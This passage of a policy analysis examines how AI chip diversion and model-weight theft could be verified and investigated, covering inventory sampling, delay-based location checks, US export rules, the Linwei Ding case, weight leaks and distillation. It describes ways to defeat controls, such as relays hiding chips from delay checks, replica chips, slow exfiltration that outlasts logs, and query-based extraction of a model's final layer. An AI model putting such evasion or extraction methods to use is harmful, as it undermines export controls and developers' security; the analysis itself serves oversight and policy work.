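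The accounts would still have to record broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and a dishonest owner could sell working chips and record them as broken. An inspector could guard against this by asking to see the broken chips.

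### An exact count that nobody keeps

BIS knows how many chips suppliers have exported to a buyer but not how many the buyer still holds, so it can't calculate how many are missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that chip export controls assume somebody can check where the chips are after the sale but provide no means to do it. The discrepancy in Megaspeed's stock came to light only because reporters compared customs records with Nvidia's count.

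BIS required foreign data centre operators that it had approved as Data Center Validated End Users to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These records were the closest thing BIS had to a running balance, but the rule of November 2026 ended the programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Changes of ownership are another difficulty. A nuclear licence makes one firm responsible for the uranium in its plant, whereas a chip often has several owners in turn. To keep a running balance, each owner would have to report its sale to the same register. If a reseller abroad didn't report a sale, the register would still show the reseller holding those chips. Checking serial numbers might not correct the register, because people can move the labels, as they allegedly did with the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

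Malaysia may come closer to a real balance. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could then check one figure against the other. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site that has imported 1,000 of them should use about 10 megawatts, excluding cooling, when all are busy. If it uses only 5 megawatts, half the servers may be idle, still in boxes or gone. The check is coarse because, as Ansari notes, a power meter cannot distinguish AI work from other heavy computing.

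### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Since nobody keeps the balance, every figure for missing chips is an estimate or a partial count. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate, without a range, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000.

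The ranges are wide because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected, starting from the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. If the known schemes moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second. Evidence from the known schemes alone cannot establish which share is correct.

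Documented cases account for far fewer chips. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips through South-East Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 360 chips. At the same price, the $510 million of servers that US prosecutors say Super Micro's customer sent to China in spring 2025 would hold about 13,600 chips.

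Press estimates fall in between. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) repeats a report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached forbidden destinations in the three months to July 2025, or about 27,000 chips at that price. Two years at the same pace would bring the total to roughly 210,000, less than half the CSET figure. Bloomberg found plans for dozens of data centres in western China with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. US officials now think smugglers have delivered at least that many, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Building plans alone are weak evidence, since an operator may never manage to buy the chips it plans for.

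According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has. This could be true of the detected cases even if the total number of diverted chips is in the hundreds of thousands. If the US charges are accurate, the total is at least in the tens of thousands. A more precise estimate depends on a guess about what investigators have missed.

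### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

An inspector with a reliable list of serial numbers would not have to look at every chip. Suppose 5% of a large stock is missing. A chip picked at random from the list then has a 95% chance of being present, and the chance that 59 randomly picked chips are all present is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5%. An inspector who checks 59 chips therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% of the stock is missing, the inspector must check 299 chips for the same chance.

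| Share of the stock missing | Chips missing from a stock of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

If the same share of chips is missing, the size of the stock hardly matters, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But a government may care more about the number of missing chips than the share. A thousand missing chips are 10% of a stock of 10,000 but 0.1% of a stock of a million, so detecting the same theft takes 29 checks at the smaller company and 2,995 at the larger. Measurement error causes a similar problem at large nuclear plants, but a chip inspector can overcome the problem by doing more checks.

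The calculation assumes that each check is independent. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so an inspector who checks all eight chips in one server learns little more than from checking one. The calculation also assumes that the list is current. With 0.45% of chips failing each year, a sample of 299 from a year-old list would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one chip that staff had since replaced. Unless the operator had recorded the replacement, an honest data centre would appear to be missing a chip.

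Replicas cause a much more serious problem. If 5% of the chips have been replaced with replicas and nine in ten replicas pass as real, only 0.5% of the stock will look wrong. The chance that 59 checks find anything drops from 95% to about 26%, and the inspector would need 598 checks to bring it back to 95%. If every replica passes, an inspector could check the entire stock and still report that it was complete.

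Making each check more reliable helps more than adding checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then using a powered-on chip's cryptographic key to verify its identity. An empty case with a copied serial number on its sticker could pass the first check but not the second, because it lacks the key needed to answer a fresh challenge.

### Five ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald describe several methods that they think the government could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are their untested judgements of how reliably each method would detect a violation.

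| Method | Main cost | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Staff time, some of which software could save | Sales by US firms and their foreign subsidiaries | Low |
| Site visits | Travel, trained staff, disruption for the host | One building on one day | High |
| Video walkthroughs | Staff time and secure equipment | The parts of a building that the camera shows | Medium |
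| Random return requests | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | The selected chips, within a day or two | High |
| Delay-based location checks | Up to $12.5 million a year for servers, plus software | Every chip that is running and connected | High |

An auditor can trace documents by picking chips at random and following each one through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records to the building where it should be. This would catch a firm that sells carelessly or whose own records contradict each other. It works poorly against smugglers, because they forge papers, and the trace usually stops at the first foreign reseller that declines to share its records.

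A site visit is harder to defeat, but the inspector has to do more than read labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether machines work, checking the stickers for tampering, and comparing the people present with a list of names sent in advance. The last precaution comes from the Super Micro indictment, which alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. Even without a reliable stock list, a visit may show that the building lacks the room or power for the chips it is supposed to hold.

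In a video walkthrough, data centre staff carry a camera where the auditor directs. This saves the auditor a trip, but the staff could substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. The auditor therefore makes unexpected requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Nuclear inspectors also use cameras, in sealed housings that reveal tampering. But monitoring declared sites can miss hidden activity, as the International Atomic Energy Agency learned after failing to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the late 1980s. Similarly, a camera in a Malaysian data centre would not show chips kept in an undeclared warehouse.

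Under a system of random return requests, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would examine them and send them back. The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from someone else's data centre in China. An owner could still meet it, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours, so Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use a major courier firm, whose records show where it collected the parcel. They consider removing a chip a small burden, based on data for Nvidia's A100 and H100, but newer systems put several chips on one board, and their owners would probably have to send the whole board.

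CSET's researchers are less confident in this method. They assessed whether each way of locating chips was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four standards. Video and mailed-in chips failed on security. Avellar and Grunewald warn embassy staff to expect swapped serial numbers and replicas, but they think trained staff could handle them. The disagreement partly depends on whether the embassy would power up the chip and test its key or only examine it.

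### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based checks can limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server.

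Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that, and a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. A fast reply does prove that the chip is near the server, but which places it rules out depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China's Hainan island, nearly 2,000 km away, and the mainland beyond it. The same reply to a server in Bangkok does not rule out the southern tip of China's Yunnan province, a little over 800 km away. Ruling that out would take a reply within 8 milliseconds.

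According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A distance of 32 km adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary internet delays vary by much more than that. The verifier therefore has to set a time limit that allows for slow but legitimate replies. A smuggler could use that slack by leaving a relay at the approved site and running a fast private line from it to the chip in a forbidden country. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack could hide about 100 km of private line, so a limit 10 milliseconds above the fastest legitimate reply would hide 1,000 km. They propose putting a radio inside the chip's package to make reply times more regular. In their simulation, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and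 exposed a relay from 300 km away, but it would require new hardware and so would not help with chips already sold.

A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers and falsify its timings. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so these checks would have missed a diversion in transit and could not have located the boxed equipment at Megaspeed that worried officials. A long silence could justify a visit but would not prove diversion.

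The great advantage of delay checks is their low cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They draw on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from IAPS, which also published their report. Even the upper figure is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget, and they expect chip makers to pay it. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. A simulation cannot show how hard real smugglers would work to beat the system, but the result supports using delay checks on all connected chips and reserving physical inspections for those that reply too slowly or not at all.

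### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a mechanism of this kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, had argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches, which let an outsider disable a chip remotely, would help hackers and hostile governments.

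Reber's argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against location checks. According to Infobae, the bill would let the authorities locate a chip but not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licence before operating. A fault or a stolen signing key in that system could stop honest customers' computers.

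Foster also disputes that tracking is infeasible. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account became more credible on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. It gave no start date.

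TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. But the customer installs the software on its own machines and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can therefore disable or remove it. If Nvidia cut off customers whose chips stopped reporting, a neocloud would have a strong incentive to comply, but a company set up to divert a single large order would have a much weaker one.

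The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved sharply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it unanimously in March. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

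The version the committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and notes that periodic on-site audits would satisfy it. She has no legal training, but her objection is sound, because an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back for the day or prepare replicas. If Commerce chose audits without requiring surprise visits, the law would mostly repeat the kind of inspection that smugglers have allegedly already learned to fool.

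### When every chip is where it should be

A Chinese company that is barred from buying certain chips can still rent them in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and download the AI model it has trained. Counting the hardware cannot reveal this remote access, even if every chip is genuine, sits in its assigned rack and answers a nearby server within two milliseconds. Nuclear accounting has no such gap, because nobody can build a bomb with uranium that stays in another country's vault. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American firm or an intermediary with ties to China.

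WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026, BIS reversed that position for large customers with an interim final rule. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented, and this one has a 60-day comment period. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which is unusual for a rule about BIS's own controls.

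The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a covered company. Covered companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one, and renting through an intermediary does not avoid the threshold. Operators already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. MeriTalk reports an exception for computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

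The rule newly requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These reports and the licence files could give BIS much better records of which chips enter the five countries, though not of which remain there.

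A customer below the threshold can still have considerable computing power. A chip's total output is its peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed it achieves and the time it runs. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 40% of peak, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities and treats it as a systemic risk. A company just below the American threshold could almost reach that figure in 12 months. It might also rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers, each of which would see only its own third of the total.

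To enforce the limit, an auditor has to examine how chips are used instead of where they are. Ansari considers billing records the most readily available evidence, because providers already log which chips each customer used and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report these totals twice a year and share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud, so that a customer could not hide by splitting its work among them. The logs identify an account, but the rule depends on who ultimately owns the company behind it, so a front company with a clean ownership record could pass the check. Katten says that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use. This discourages deliberate ignorance but does not help a supplier that receives convincing lies.

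Past rentals are now in dispute as well. An October 2023 BIS rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips whose computing power such a company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds that surprising, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. If BIS tried to penalise an old deal, the supplier could cite the agency's advice that computing services fell outside its rules.

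BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the new rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The House has passed that bill, which would let Commerce require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Nvidia says it is applying the November rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott approved for the defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, also has provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

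## How would suspected diversion of model weights be investigated?

Someone who steals a trained AI model's weights copies them and leaves the originals intact, so a stock count would not reveal the theft. Investigators have to look for traces of the copying or for the copy itself.

Model weights can be copied at almost no cost and sent abroad without passing through customs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive or transfer over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Recovering the drive would not end the case, because the thief could have made more copies.

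### What evidence remains

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | How soon it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened or copied the files, and when | Who was using the account | Weeks to years, depending on settings |
| Network logs | How much data left, and for which address | What encrypted data contained | Often weeks |
| Insider behaviour | Motive, opportunity, attempts at concealment | Whether the person took anything | Camera footage in weeks, travel records in years |
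| Cloud and payment records | Who rented servers large enough to run the model | Which model ran on them | Usually years |
| A model that behaves alike | A possible common origin | Theft, distillation or shared training data | When its owner retrains or withdraws it |
| Fingerprints in weights or outputs | That one model descends from another | Who copied it, and when | Gradually, with further training |

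Logs are the best evidence of who copied the weights, but many systems delete them automatically. Google Cloud's standard settings, for example, keep logs of who read data for 30 days, and only if the customer has switched them on. A thief who sent out a terabyte at one megabit per second would need about 93 days, and by the end the logs from the first two months would be gone. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit makes a theft slower and easier to interrupt, but it also spreads the evidence over a longer period, so the developer has to keep its logs longer.

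US investigators can stop some of this loss by asking an online provider to preserve its existing records. The provider must do so for 90 days, even without a court order, and the government can extend this by another 90. The request cannot recover records the provider has already deleted.

If the logs are gone, investigators may still be able to identify a copy by testing how it behaves. In June 2024 the Chinese firm ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University accused a team of Stanford students of presenting the Chinese team's model as their own. The students' model could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, which the Chinese team had trained its model to do using unpublished scans, and both models made the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model. The dispute was about credit, because the original was free to download, but the same test would work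 on stolen weights.

A developer can also plant such a test deliberately. For example, it could train its model to answer ten secret prompts with ten random four-digit numbers. An unrelated model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each number, and about a one in eight billion chance of getting three right. If the developer never uses those prompts on its public service, a rival model trained only on the original model's answers should fail the test too. Investigators can't run the test if a thief keeps the model private, because they have no way to send it the prompts.

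Models also have natural fingerprints. At each step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers by a fixed table to get a score for each of the *V* word fragments it might write next. If *d* is 8,192 and *V* is 128,000, every possible set of scores lies in an 8,192-dimensional slice of a 128,000-dimensional space. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that this slice identifies the model and that an outsider can reconstruct it from enough scores. A cautious thief would publish only the text, so investigators may not have the scores they need.

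Comparing the weights themselves is more direct, but the result can still be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied basing its model on another company's. A high correlation proves little until investigators know how often unrelated models score as high.

### The case of Linwei Ding

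The closest completed prosecution concerns technology for training models rather than the weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000. The jury found that he had stolen over 2,000 pages, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

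According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company. They also said an intern used his identification card while he was in China to make it seem he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

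In early December 2023 Google questioned Ding about newer uploads he had made from China. He said he had wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

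Ding's behaviour therefore exposed him, and investigators then used the logs to establish what he had done. By then, nineteen months had passed since the first upload, so if Google had kept logs for only a year, it would have lost the records for more than half of the upload period.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He held that no rational jury could be sure that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese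 government talent programme only later in 2023, after the uploads.

On 1 September 2026, more than four years after the first upload, the judge sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions need much less proof than a conviction, and in October the State Department imposed them on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

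### Weights that have already leaked

Three confirmed, well-documented losses of model weights happened in different ways. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating models soon appeared online. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA language model, and within about a week somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed it answered much like a closed model from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, and said the copy carried a watermark.

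Anyone could download these weights, so nobody had to prove that they had leaked. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but copies were already circulating. Mensch only suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. No prosecution over any of the three leaks has become public. A spy agency that stole weights would keep them to itself, so public leaks are a poor guide to how often spy agencies steal weights.

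### Which crimes a prosecutor could charge

Theft of trade secrets is the charge that best fits diversion of model weights. Prosecutors must show that the weights were valuable because they were secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to protect them, and that the accused meant to benefit someone else, knowing that this would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026), but prosecutors must also show that the accused knew or intended that a foreign government or its agents would benefit, which a stolen file seldom proves by itself.

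Older property law fits the copying of model weights badly because the owner still has the weights. In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded parts of the bank's trading software to a server in Germany. An appeals court overturned his federal convictions in 2012. It held that he had not stolen "goods", since he took nothing physical and the bank still had its code. It also held that the trade-secret law did not cover software the bank never meant to sell. Congress amended that law the same year to cover products and services that a firm uses but does not sell, which should include weights that a developer runs on its own servers.

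Laws against computer intrusion apply more easily to hackers than to employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file does not break the main federal hacking law by opening it for an improper purpose. An engineer with permission to read the weights could therefore copy them without committing that offence, though trade-secret law would still apply.

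### The licence rule for weights

Export controls could in principle apply to a transfer without proof of theft. In January 2025, BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. That much computation would take 750 Nvidia H100 chips about ten years. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. BIS believed no existing model met the conditions but expected some to do so soon.

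The rule applied to every destination, and BIS would normally have refused a licence for any outside a short list of allies. It also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. As Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out, a Chinese company could have needed a US licence to give its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had great difficulty detecting such a transfer.

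BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in force. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had called the promise only the start of a process. The administration drafted a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew it from White House review in March, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the category for weights and, as Holland & Knight notes, the provision on weights trained abroad, and created no new category to replace them.

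For 18 months, exporting covered weights without a licence was illegal, but officials had promised not to enforce the rule. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that someone who exported weights during that period acted willfully. Closed weights should still count as US technology, so sending them to an embargoed country or a party on the Entity List may need a licence. Under a January 2026 rule on exports of H200-class chips to China, cloud companies receiving the chips must also promise not to transfer weights trained on them, according to National Law Review.

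BIS can also restrict a single model by letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had to disable them for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but Anthropic considered those bypasses minor. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes it as most likely an "is informed" letter and calls its breadth unprecedented. Commerce dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

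The order concerned access to a service, and nobody had alleged a theft. But it shows that BIS could control a developer's weights within a day if it suspected they were about to leave. Such a letter binds only the firm that receives it, so it would be of little use against a hacker or after the weights had gone.

### Distillation is a different act

A company can imitate a rival's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the rival's servers, so distillation is not diversion of weights, though it may break the rival's terms of service. If the company opened accounts under false names, fraud law may also apply.

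Queries sent through a model's public interface can reveal a small part of its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used such queries to recover the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was still distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies.

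DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in a September 2025 *Nature* paper. Its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages they used contained some text written by other models. In April 2026, China's embassy in Washington rejected the broader American accusations as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. Other critics replied that American developers had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission.

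Whether 150,000 exchanges matter depends on how they are used. If each contained 2,000 word fragments, the total would be 300 million, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason, so a well-chosen set about a fifth that size could be useful. Anthropic has the account records that would settle who asked what, but outsiders have had to rely on its summary, and even the full records would not show what a rival did with the answers.

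### Who has to be told

No general US federal law requires a developer to report stolen weights. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, though the Attorney General can delay the disclosure for national security. A 2022 law provides for reports to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, but only from firms that the agency's rules treat as critical infrastructure. Otherwise, reporting a theft to the FBI is voluntary.

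California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, treats unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A foreign government could therefore copy a company's best model and study it for years without triggering the duty to report, if nobody was hurt. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

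The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can comply. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the removal of weights. Other deadlines include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health (ALLAI, 2025). The deadlines run from when there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A developer that does not sign has to rely on the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which is about harm and does not mention stolen weights.

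### When the developer holds the evidence

In a chip diversion case, investigators can compare the seller's records with those of customs, banks and freight firms. But after a suspected theft of model weights, the developer holds almost all the early evidence. The developer may be the victim, a negligent custodian or, if a senior employee arranged the transfer, a suspect. Its logs would help investigators in all three cases, but it has a clear interest in handing them over only if it is the victim.

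Even a developer that is the victim of diversion may hesitate to report it, because disclosure can frighten customers and investors and raise questions about its security. Trade-secret law also discourages candour, because a developer that admits to careless protection gives the defence an argument that it had not taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. A careless firm may therefore prefer to blame a sophisticated foreign state, or to conclude that nothing important was lost.

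OpenAI had to decide whether to report a breach in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but OpenAI had a stake in the decision, and the FBI is better able to find out who a hacker works for.

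### Proposals for logs, access and reports

Longer log retention is the cheapest reform. In 2021 the White House told federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18. Logs kept for those 30 months would have covered all of Ding's activity before Google found it. The EU code requires signatories to keep their documents about a serious incident for at least five years, but the ordinary logs may be gone by the time anyone recognises an incident.

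A dishonest developer could edit its own logs. To make such edits detectable, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each day's logs and deposit it with an outside body. Changing a single character in the logs would change the hash, so an investigator could later detect any alteration. The outside body would never have to read the logs. This method cannot reveal an event that the developer never recorded.

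Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2024 that developers keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. They aimed to prevent theft, but these limits would also help an investigator, who could check 20 accounts much faster than 2,000. The EU code requires background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights, according to ASIS International. Such checks might not have helped much in Ding's case, because his outside business began after Google hired him.

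Access for outside investigators is harder to arrange. A forensic firm hired by the developer can start at once, but the developer chooses the firm's questions and decides what to publish, as Super Micro did after its internal investigation. The FBI is more independent, but it needs a reason to seek access and either the developer's consent or a court order. A regulator with a standing right to inspect the logs would need none of these. But if the regulator held the logs, a spy who obtained them could learn the developer's defences in detail, so inspectors should probably read them on the developer's premises.

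The main dispute about reporting is over what should trigger a report. California requires one only after an injury, while nuclear plants must report any alarm they cannot explain. Requiring developers to report every security alert would overwhelm an agency with false alarms. They could instead be required to report, confidentially, any suspected copying of weights that they cannot explain within a few days. This would produce far fewer reports, and investigators would receive them while most of the logs still existed.
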